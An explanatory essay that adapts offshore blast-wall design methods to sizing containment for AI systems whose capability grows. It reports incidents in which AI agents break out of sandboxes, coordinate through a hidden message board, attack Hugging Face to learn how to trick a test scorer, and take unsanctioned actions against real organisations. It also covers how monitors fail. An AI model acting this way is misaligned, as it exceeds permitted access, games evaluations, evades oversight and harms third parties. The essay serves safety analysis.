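# Sizing containment for an AI system whose capability grows over time

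## How barriers are sized when the hazard stays the same

AI containment is the set of barriers that limit what an AI system can reach or affect while people train, test or use it. A barrier is one layer of containment, such as a sandbox that blocks the system's access to most of a computer, or a monitor that can stop a run. A breach occurs when the system reaches something that its containment should have blocked.

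Developers choose barriers against a hazard that they assess at a particular moment. The system may later gain capability through further training, new tools or accumulated context, so a barrier that was strong enough in March can be too weak in September, even if the barrier itself hasn't changed. Sizing containment for growing capability means allowing for this growth when choosing barriers. Many of the concepts come from older branches of engineering. Offshore oil and gas is a useful example because its engineers have documented in some detail how they get from a list of possible accidents to the strength of a particular wall. Their method depends on the hazard staying roughly constant.

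### Escalation analysis

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants handling dangerous substances. A small accident at such a plant can lead to larger ones, a process engineers call escalation. For example, a gas leak ignites, the explosion bends a wall and tears a pipe on the far side, the torn pipe feeds a fire, and the fire heats a vessel until it bursts.

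*Explosion Consequence Assessment*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists ten significant explosions on North Sea installations between 1973 and 1997. All ten did significant damage to the installation, and five injured or killed people. Ten explosions are enough to establish the danger but far too few to determine how strong a given wall should be, so engineers have to model accidents that have not happened.

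Melville and Dickens, in *Extension of onshore basis of safety philosophy to performance standards*, describe how they did this for a large British operator's existing platforms. A team of operations staff, engineers and combustion specialists followed the oil and gas from the wells to the export pipes. They divided it into the quantities that emergency valves could isolate, and asked how each quantity might escape. For each release they calculated how much of the surrounding module the gas could fill and what pressure would result if it ignited. Then they compared that pressure with what the nearby walls and equipment could bear. Anything that would give way was a path to a secondary release. For fires they used a simple model in which flames heat the steel of a pipe or vessel, the pressure it can hold drops, and eventually it may burst.

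The team first ignored the platform's existing shutdown systems to find out whether each scenario required such systems. They then added protective measures (automatic isolation, rapid venting of the remaining gas, better ventilation, relief panels, stronger walls), reran the calculation, and kept the measures that made a significant difference. They had decided beforehand that an escape route would count as lost once the heat reaching it exceeded 10 kilowatts per square metre. The limit for a muster point, where people may have to stand and wait, was 4 kilowatts per square metre.

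A bow-tie diagram is a common way to show how barriers relate to an accident. *Decision Support for Dynamic Barrier Management for Offshore Operations* (Nelson, Ahluwalia and Matuszak) applies it to deepwater drilling. The accident sits in the middle, with the threats that could cause it on the left and the possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the accident, while those on the right limit its consequences. A blast wall belongs on the right because it is meant to keep an explosion in one module from causing an accident in the next, and does nothing to prevent the initial leak or spark. To prevent escalation, Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, requires operators to separate a facility's main areas with fire and explosion divisions, sufficient distance, or both.

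### From a list of leaks to the strength of a wall

A barrier's design load is the severity of event that engineers build it to withstand. For a blast wall, the load is overpressure, the pressure above atmospheric pressure, which engineers give in barg. Designing for the worst explosion anyone can model is usually impractical because the resulting loads are typically well beyond what a structure can realistically take (Howell and Middha, 2020, *On the 10-4 /yr criterion for blast overpressure*).

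Norway sets a frequency instead. Under Havtil's *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, accidental loads with an annual likelihood of 1 in 10,000 or more must not cause the loss of a main safety function, such as keeping an escape route open. So the designer needs to know the pressure that explosions will exceed at the wall about once in 10,000 years, and the wall must withstand at least that pressure.

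Samdal (2023), in *Risk informed decision support in development projects (RISP)*, a collection of reports by Norwegian operators and their consultants, sets out the usual route to the number:

1. Analysts estimate how often leaks of each size will occur, using North Sea records that begin in 1992.
2. They simulate how the escaping gas spreads, for many combinations of leak position, leak direction and wind.
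3. An ignition model turns the simulated clouds into yearly frequencies of ignited clouds of each size.
4. Further simulations explode clouds of various sizes in various places and give the pressure on the wall.
5. The analysts combine frequencies and pressures into an exceedance curve, which shows for every pressure how often per year an explosion at least that strong will hit the wall.

A full study may involve about 1,000 simulations of spreading gas and another 300 to 400 of explosions, and often takes two or three months.

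The arithmetic of the last step is easy enough to do by hand. Glynn (2011), in *Use of the exceedance curve approach in occupied building risk assessment*, works through 24 invented explosion scenarios at a plant with two process units. His target is an onshore building, but a wall calls for the same sum. He sorts the scenarios from the highest pressure to the lowest and adds up the frequencies from the top. Some of his rows, restated per 100,000 years:

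| Pressure (thousandths of a bar) | Frequency of this scenario | Frequency of this pressure or more |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 4 |
| 450 | 4 | 8 |
| 400 | 3 | 11 |
| 400 | 3 | 14 |
| 375 | 4 | 18 |
| 250 | 10 | 47 |
| 60 | 300 | about 1,200 |

Once in 10,000 years is the same as 10 times in 100,000. The running total passes 10 between the rows for 450 and 400, and Glynn reads off a design load of just over 400. A design load of 250 would be too low, even though the 250 scenario alone has a frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 years. All the stronger explosions also count, and together they would overload a wall built for 250 nearly four times as often as the criterion allows.

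*New paradigms for determining structural design loads for blast* (Howell and Middha, 2018) gives the curve for a real wall on a floating production vessel, where the pressure at a frequency of once in 10,000 years is 2 barg. Traditionally, the structural engineer would apply 2 barg to the whole wall. When Howell and Middha drew a separate curve for each panel, they found that pressure only in the bottom right corner, next to a crowded, high-pressure compression module, and much lower values at the other end. By comparison, Samdal's design loads for 49 Norwegian modules range from 0.15 to 1.20 barg, with a median of 0.70.

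The criterion allows some explosions stronger than the design load, and how much that matters depends on the shape of the curve. Blast design lets the structure deform permanently and omits the usual safety factors, so Glynn warns that a pressure slightly above the design value can do significant damage. He therefore compares the design load with the largest load on the curve. In one of his examples these are 450 and 500 millibars, so the owner might as well consider building for the worst case. In another, a control room, they are 145 and 500 millibars, and a modest error in the frequencies would change the design load greatly.

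Errors of that kind are common. When a Norwegian operator asked five consultancies to analyse the same platform, four arrived at loads between 0.5 and 1.1 barg and the fifth at about 2, according to a 2018 paper by Howell and Middha. In the same paper, six interpretations of one ignition model gave design loads from 2 barg to more than 4.5. Two years later, Howell and Middha called the approach "simply not credible" after reviewing studies in which the load ranged from several barg to zero, depending on which supposedly credible release and ignition frequencies the analyst picked. They would rather compare each design with a notional reference platform, so that errors in the inputs mostly cancel. That seems sensible, though the industry would first have to agree on what the reference platform looks like. They object mainly to the frequencies and much less to the simulated physics, so their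 objection would apply even more strongly where frequencies are harder to obtain.

Samdal describes how projects have to freeze their explosion loads early in design, when the computer model of the platform still lacks much of its pipework and the list of possible leaks is incomplete. Engineers compensate by adding contingency to the inputs and often to the result. A blast wall, like containment for an AI system, therefore has to suit something that does not exist yet. But a platform's layout changes slowly once it is finished, while the AI system's capability keeps growing.

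### The same steps for a contained AI system

A developer who tests an AI system will often nest several layers around it. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and functions the system can use. The sandbox may sit inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates what runs inside it from the physical machine. A network perimeter controls which connections can leave the test environment. A monitor, which can be a person or a program, watches what the system does and counts as a barrier if it can stop the run.

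The counterpart of the leak is an attempt, meaning any action by the system that would take it past a barrier if the barrier failed. An attempt need not involve hostile intent, since a system working on a task may run into a restriction and look for another route. The load is the capability that the system uses in the attempt, including its skill, its tools and the effort it can sustain. Capability, unlike pressure, has no unit, so any scale for this load will be a proxy. One candidate is the length of task that the system can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The design load of a sandbox is the most capable attempt that its builders intend it to stop.

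Escalation applies fairly directly to AI containment. A system that gets out of its sandbox may find files or access rights in the virtual machine that make the network perimeter easier to pass. An analyst can follow Melville and Dickens by starting from each initial failure, asking what the system could then reach, and going through the sequence once as if the later layers were absent. The network perimeter is probably the closest equivalent to a blast wall, since it keeps a failure inside one test from spreading to the developer's other systems.

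In principle, the developer could now rank attempts from most to least capable, add up their frequencies from the top down to draw an exceedance curve, and build containment that would be overloaded no more often than is tolerable. The offshore figure of once in 10,000 years does not automatically apply here, so someone would have to choose a tolerable frequency based on the consequences of a breach.

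These invented numbers illustrate what such a curve assumes. A system tries to get past its sandbox 50 times a month, and one attempt in 50 is serious. The sandbox fails against one serious attempt in 200 and stops all attempts that aren't serious. Breaches therefore occur at a rate of 0.005 a month. This is the hazard rate, the chance of breach per unit of time given that no breach has yet occurred. Exposure is the number of attempts or running hours during which a breach could occur, here 600 attempts a year. The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over a period, which gives 0.06 for the year. The chance of at least one breach that year is about 5.8 per cent, slightly below the cumulative hazard, which also counts possible repeat breaches. If explosions exceed a blast wall's design load once in 10,000 years, the wall's cumulative hazard over 25 years of service is only 0.0025.

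Each of the invented inputs is an assumption that something stays fixed.

The figure of 50 attempts a month sets how often the barrier is loaded. A fixed rate is defensible offshore, where Samdal reports that leak frequency rises directly with the number of equipment items and that the records establish the frequency of even large leaks to within a factor of two. No record of that length exists for current contained AI systems, and their exposure can jump overnight if a developer runs more copies or lets each run go on longer.

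Using a figure of one serious attempt in 50 means treating the severity of attempts as constant. The strength of an explosion is limited by the fuel, the size of the module and the density of its pipework, all of which are on the drawings. But the share of an AI system's attempts that are serious depends on what the system can do.

The one failure in 200 is the probability that the barrier fails when it is called on, which offshore engineers call the probability of failure on demand. This probability varies even for offshore barriers. *Dynamic assessment of safety barriers preventing escalation in offshore Oil&Gas* (Bubbico, Lee and colleagues, 2020) puts the failure probability of blowdown, the emergency emptying of process equipment, at about 2 per cent for small leaks and 18 per cent for large ones in the same year, because a larger leak requires more valves to work. More capable attempts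 would presumably defeat a sandbox more often too. Growing capability would then raise both the share of attempts that are serious and the failure probability. If both doubled, and the number of attempts also doubled, the hazard rate would be eight times as high.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the four layers to get a tiny overall probability is valid only if the layers fail independently. In the model by Bubbico and colleagues they do not, because several barriers depend on the same leak detectors. The layers around an AI system all have to contain the same system, and whatever skill got it through one layer may well help it through the next.

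### How offshore engineers keep the assessment current

Barriers wear out, and offshore engineers have methods for tracking this. Nelson and colleagues start from the risk level that a platform's designers establish for regulatory approval. After that, valves stick and sensors drift, and staff may keep trusting a barrier that no longer works. Nelson and colleagues propose monitoring barriers continuously, deciding in advance which readings mean that a barrier has degraded, and telling operators which repair will return the risk to its original level.

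One of their own cases, the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, does not quite fit. The preventer was a set of valves and cutting rams meant to seal the well, but because of its design it could not shear off-centre drill pipe even in perfect repair. Monitoring its condition therefore could not have been enough.

Bubbico and colleagues calculated how often fire would escalate on Goliat, a floating platform in the Barents Sea, by multiplying the frequency of leaks by the probability that a leak escalates. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events whose probabilities change as evidence comes in, and updated it with each year's figures from the Norwegian regulator on leaks and barrier failures. For the deluge system, which sprays water on a fire, the failure probability was 0.008 in 2010, 0.187 in 2011 and 0.007 in 2012. Blowdown also did badly in 2011, and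 the calculated frequency of escalation peaked that year before falling to its lowest value in 2012. They worked back through the network and traced the peak to the barriers against escalation, especially blowdown.

This was a simulation that used a hypothetical start date of 2010 and figures for the whole Norwegian industry, because Goliat started producing only in 2016. It shows that yearly updating is feasible and can identify the weak barrier, but it provides little evidence about Goliat itself.

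The hazard was also steady in their input data. Large leaks made up between 3.2 and 4.1 per cent of all leaks in each of the seven years, while the failure probability of the deluge system varied by a factor of more than 20. The barriers and, to a degree, the conditions around them changed, but the oil and gas did not become harder to contain. A contained AI system can reverse this pattern. The sandbox may work exactly as it did when it was installed, and pass every check on its condition, while the attempts it has to stop become more capable from month to month.

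## How a contained AI system becomes more capable

Developers plan any further training of a contained AI system and choose its tools and computing budget. But context, such as notes, earlier results and messages from other systems, can build up while the system runs without anyone deciding to add it. People are therefore less likely to notice when context changes the load on a barrier.

### Further training

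An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers save the weights at intervals and call each saved version a checkpoint. A later checkpoint may be noticeably more capable than an earlier one, even if it has the same product name and runs in the same sandbox.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the first checkpoint finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer checkpoint finished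 in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time. Results on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, make it more likely that the improvement is real. The earlier checkpoint got stuck partway through, and the newer one became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

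Neither result directly measures what a sandbox must withstand. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access. For sizing containment, comparing the two results is more useful than either score alone, because the success rate rose while the test and the model's name stayed the same.

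Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. The May result belongs to the stronger version. Both versions therefore existed before the May report, so the gap between the two dates does not represent a month of growth, and the dates do not show how long the training between the versions took.

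Epoch AI, a research organisation, also combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. On many of these tests the early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The April version was about seven months ahead, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. If these estimates are roughly right, the later training added about four months of ordinary progress, though the intervals are wide and the gain could have been much less.

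A developer can fail to notice that a model in training has become more capable than its last assessment showed. Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI traces part of the confusion to results from the early checkpoint. A developer makes the same mistake, with worse consequences, if it sizes a sandbox from a test of one checkpoint and then runs a later checkpoint in it.

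Training can also change how often a system tries to get past a barrier. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes this happening to some of its agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. During training, a fault in the setup sometimes made a task impossible to complete with the tools provided. Some agents then explored their surroundings, found an unintended way to produce the required result, and received the reward for success. Training strengthens behaviour that leads to reward, so later versions explored more.

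OpenAI established this afterwards by reviewing the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In one training run that contributed to an unreleased research model, agents probed infrastructure outside their task at an increasing rate. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the more serious instances, such as passing on data that the other agent should not have had, rose sharply, which a count of the total alone would not have shown.

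Training can therefore increase both the number of attempts and the share that are serious. A test like The Last Ones could show the growth in skill but not the growth in the number of attempts, because the model is instructed to attack and the test only measures how far it gets.

### Tools and computing budget

The same checkpoint can do more if it has longer to work. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it runs, rather than during training. Developers often limit it by capping the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

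AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its shorter cybersecurity tests, so that it can compare models over time. Six of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The comparison is clean because only the token limit changed, but it covers a single task. The Last Ones provides broader evidence. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on that test, 40 times the usual limit, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the maximum.

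AISI also finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets. A developer who used last year's model to estimate the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens would probably underestimate the gain for this year's model.

Tools also affect what a model can do. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes and see the results of its actions. AISI uses a simple scaffold and acknowledges that a stronger one would produce higher scores, but its published figures do not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the budget. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed post-training enhancements, such as tool use, better prompting and scaffolds. They estimated that most of these improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

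Capability can grow immediately through this channel, because a developer can raise a token limit or connect a new tool by changing a setting before the next run. That developer may be a researcher who wants better test results and has no reason to think about the sandbox, and the people responsible for the sandbox may never hear of the change.

The software around a model can also make it safer. After the incident that prompted its technical report, OpenAI built a test of how often models try to compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100, with no change to the weights, when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products instead of the lighter setup that researchers use. Tests of maximum capability usually leave out such protections on purpose, so containment has to withstand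 more in the laboratory than around the finished product.

AISI's experience in July 2026 shows what an AI system can do with one additional tool, in this case a live internet connection. The institute ran seven models on an old simulated network and a new one to compare the two networks, for 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents worked inside virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems. AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. It expected the agents to attack only the simulated networks.

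In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July and ended after AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says the margin was narrow in several cases.

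No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines, so AISI's barrier was adequate for what the agents did. AISI had almost no controls on their internet use. It had not told the agents how they could use the connection, and it did not monitor the runs in real time. It has since begun to add finer network controls and real-time monitoring, and it now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation.

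Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. The runs were not independent, so the large difference between the models may be less meaningful than it looks. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left behind.

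### Accumulated context

A model's context is the text available to it as it works, including its instructions, what it has already tried and the results. A short session produces little context, but an agent that works for days can learn a lot about its sandbox. If it can save notes or exchange messages, some of that knowledge may outlast the session.

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

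In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The sandbox, which was meant to block outside access, held for about an hour before the model found a vulnerability and published its result. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and blocking the model's access afterwards could not take that information back. Six later record entries cite the method.

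OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long sessions. A long context can raise the hazard because the agent has found out more about its surroundings and the original restrictions have less influence on what it does. Long sessions also weaken monitors that judge one action at a time, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

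OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. The company paused the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access.

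These observations do not isolate the effect of context, because OpenAI had also trained the new model to be persistent. A persistent model has longer sessions, which give it more context to work with. Whether persistence or context contributed more makes little difference for the sandbox, but it matters for testing, because a developer who tests a persistent model for ten minutes will learn little about how it behaves ten hours into a session.

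Context can also pass from one agent to another. AISI reports that during the 122 runs, one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026), in a post on tests by outside partners, adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Each run started in a fresh virtual machine, which erased the agents' local files but not what they had written elsewhere.

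This is probably the hardest kind of capability gain for a developer to notice, because there is no new checkpoint to test and no setting to record. Three days into a run, the system still has the same name, weights and tools as when the developer assessed it at the start.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its post about long-running models on the same day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Further training, a large computing budget and shared context all contributed to the break-in.

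The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had placed each of them in a sandbox that should have kept it off the internet. The sandbox should also have fully isolated it from the other agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. There were tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show what the models could really do.

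The dates in OpenAI's technical report show roughly how long the containment held. On 8 May, during ordinary training, an agent tried to reach the internet through an internal service and failed. By 26 May, 18 days later, other agents had succeeded. OpenAI found a serious compromise of the service on 5 July, repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, by a different route. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

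The drop from 18 days to about one suggests how little time a repair may provide. It does not measure growth in capability, because the July tests involved a different kind of task and probably far more attempts.

Training had prepared some of the agents to set up a new message board after the first was restricted. In May, agents had begun leaving messages for one another on the internal service, which gradually became a message board. OpenAI trained the research model while that board and the unintended internet access were available. Repairs in early July restricted the service but did not change the model's weights. On 8 July, agents running on the research model set up a new message board by another method.

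To measure maximum capability, OpenAI gave the agents a range of token budgets, some far larger than its commercial products allow. It found that agents with more tokens to reason with were more likely to probe the sandbox and eventually join the board. The agents also had a reason to keep looking, because no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. Those 198 tasks are 22 per cent of the test, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

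The effect of shared context is clearest in METR's review. About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in the attack. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined. One agent coordinated much of the work and for a time sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work from that agent, directly or through others.

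The agents' main goal was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues. METR estimates that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack soon after it began. Their chains of thought show they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

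METR concludes that the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even over a long run. This was partly because some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances on the test, and the others learned from the results. A lone agent that ruined its own run could not have used what it learned. Even a careful assessment of one agent at a time would therefore have underestimated how strong the containment needed to be.

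It is harder to know how much the message board helped. METR had no comparison group of similar agents without one, and it says that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them. The agents never found a general way to trick the scorer during the period reviewed. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent only six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of what went wrong with the containment comes mostly from OpenAI.

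OpenAI staff noticed parts of this in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and the board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Even after the compromise of 5 July, the leaders of incident detection and response did not realise the significance of the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. That seems fair, and OpenAI itself says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

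The staff seem to have treated each event as a fault to repair, which was a reasonable way to handle the fault itself. But the events also showed that the agents could now defeat a barrier that had stopped them a few weeks earlier. After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI put stronger virtual machines around all such research workloads, removed the compromised service from that environment, initially cut off all outgoing connections, and paused work on the research model.

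### Misconfiguration or growing capability?

Someone could read these events as badly configured tests that have little to do with growing capability. On this view, a developer who sets up sandboxes properly need not worry much about how capable the next checkpoint is.

The best example for this view comes from Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's post on outside partners, Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and got in through what seems to have been a basic weakness. OpenAI stresses that there was no sophisticated escape.

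Anthropic's July 2026 disclosures appear to fit the same pattern. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). Faulty tasks also contributed in other cases. Some of AISI's prompts misled agents into believing that they could not solve the challenge within its rules, and the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test gave agents a motive to cheat.

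The two explanations are compatible, however. A flaw can sit in a sandbox for years without causing a breach if no system inside is able or inclined to find it. The same sandbox becomes dangerous once a system can find and exploit the flaw. Suppose a sandbox has four flaws that would take a skilled human 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours to find and exploit. A system that can manage one-hour tasks can exploit one of them, and a system that can manage 16-hour tasks can exploit three, even if nobody has misconfigured anything in the meantime. The length of tasks that AI systems can manage has been growing quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 4.7 months in its cybersecurity tests.

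A good way to separate the explanations is to ask whether a weaker system in the same setup would have caused the same breach. In Irregular's case it might well have, because the connection was open and the weakness was basic, but it would still have needed some skill. AISI reports that two years before it evaluated Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cybersecurity tasks. One of those models would probably have done little with an accidental internet connection.

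The contest submission, by contrast, is the most direct evidence that an existing flaw can become dangerous because the AI system changes, although it is a single anecdote. OpenAI reports that earlier models faced the same conflict between their sandbox and the contest's instructions, but failed to find a vulnerability and gave up on the submission. The new model found one in an hour. OpenAI does not say how long the earlier models tried or whether the sandbox was identical.

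The Hugging Face incident falls somewhere in between. OpenAI had made design choices that helped the agents, such as giving many of them the same credentials for a shared service. A more cautious design could have prevented some of what followed. But the agents also exploited vulnerabilities that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, so checking the configuration against a list of known errors would not have found them. When OpenAI closed the known routes in early July, the agents found another almost at once. OpenAI now argues that a group of agents may find and abuse even one misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. If that is right, configuration errors become more serious as models improve.

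A more decisive test would be to put an older model into the July environment, with the same number of agents and token budget, and see how far it got. The closest available evidence is the distribution of AISI's 19 actions across the seven models, five of which had the same sort of open connection and did not use it. This suggests that capability matters, but differences in the models' training or in which runs had faulty prompts could also explain the pattern. Faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent went outside the exercise even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

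AISI points to both the setup and the models in its explanation. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it kept allowing that access as new models arrived. It now says that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

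## From growing capability to a rising chance of breach

How soon a judgement like AISI's goes out of date depends on how fast the hazard rate rises. To estimate that, a developer needs a starting hazard rate, a speed of capability growth, and a rule relating capability to the success of an attempt. The speed of growth has the most data, yet published estimates of it differ by a factor of more than three.

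### Constant and growing hazard rates

Let λ (lambda) be the hazard rate per year and T the length of the period in years. If λ is constant, one can divide the period into n short intervals, each with a breach chance of about λT/n. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λT) as the intervals shrink. Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. So

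chance of at least one breach by time T = 1 − exp(−λT)

This formula gives the 5.8 per cent chance of breach for the invented sandbox with a cumulative hazard of 0.06. When λT is small, the chance of breach is almost equal to λT, so a constant rate of 1 per cent a year gives about 1, 2 and 3 per cent after one, two and three years.

Now suppose the hazard rate grows by the same proportion every month. Let λ₀ be the rate at the start, g the growth rate per year, and t the time since the start:

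λ(t) = λ₀ exp(gt)

The rate doubles every 0.693/g years, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Multiplying the rate by T no longer works, since the rate keeps changing, so one has to add it up over the period. The result is the cumulative hazard H(T):

H(T) = λ₀ (exp(gT) − 1) / g

The chance of at least one breach is 1 − exp(−H(T)). If g is close to zero, H(T) is close to λ₀T, as in the constant case.

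Reliability engineers often describe ageing parts with a different formula, the Weibull distribution. Its hazard rate is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1), where s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The rate is constant when k = 1. It rises when k is above 1, as in a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1, as when faulty parts fail early and the sound ones remain.

A Weibull hazard rate with k = 2 doubles between the first year and the second but does not double again until the fourth, whereas an exponentially growing rate always takes the same time to double. The more practical difference is the effect of replacement. In the Weibull formula, t is the age of the part, so installing a new valve resets it to zero. In λ₀ exp(gt), t follows the growing capability of the system inside the sandbox, so rebuilding the same sandbox would not lower the hazard rate.

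### From capability to the success of an attempt

In the earlier example of a sandbox with four flaws, a system could either exploit a flaw or not. In practice, success rates fall gradually as tasks get harder. METR measures this decline by giving AI models about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and letting each model attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time a skilled human would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a given success rate, so the 50 per cent horizon is where the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

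METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, h the model's 50 per cent horizon, d the time a skilled human would need, and β (beta) the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^β)

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are even simpler: they equal (h/d)^β.

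To apply this to containment, we can treat getting past a barrier as a task and let d be the time a skilled human would need to do it. Each doubling of h multiplies the odds of success by 2^β, however hard the barrier is.

Two horizons for the same model are enough to find β. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. The odds of success are 1 at the first horizon and 4 at the second, so (289/27)^β = 4, and β is about 0.58. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

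When p is small, the odds and the probability are nearly equal. A small chance of breach per attempt therefore doubles about every 1.7 horizon doublings. If horizons double every 4 months, this chance doubles about every 7 months.

If the system makes r attempts a year, the hazard rate is λ = rp. While r stays the same, λ doubles every 7 months, as p does. This corresponds to g = 0.693 × 12/7, or 1.188 per year.

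### Three years of growth

If the hazard rate starts at 1 per cent a year, then λ₀ = 0.01. After three years, exp(gT) is about 35.3, so the cumulative hazard is 0.01 × (35.3 − 1)/1.188, or 0.289. The chance of at least one breach is therefore 1 − exp(−0.289), or 25 per cent.

| Years | Hazard rate by then, per year | Cumulative hazard | Chance of breach so far | Chance with no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
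| 1 | 0.033 | 0.019 | 1.9% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.082 | 7.9% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.353 | 0.289 | 25% | 3% |

More than two-thirds of the cumulative hazard falls in the third year. The developer would learn almost nothing from an uneventful first year, because the chance of one is 98 per cent with growth and 99 per cent without it.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast for any real sandbox. The starting rate is invented, and nobody appears to have published a value of d for a real barrier. The example also assumes that growth continues at the same speed for three years, that the developer never strengthens the barrier, and that β stays at 0.58 as models improve. The result is very sensitive to the speed of growth and the value of β.

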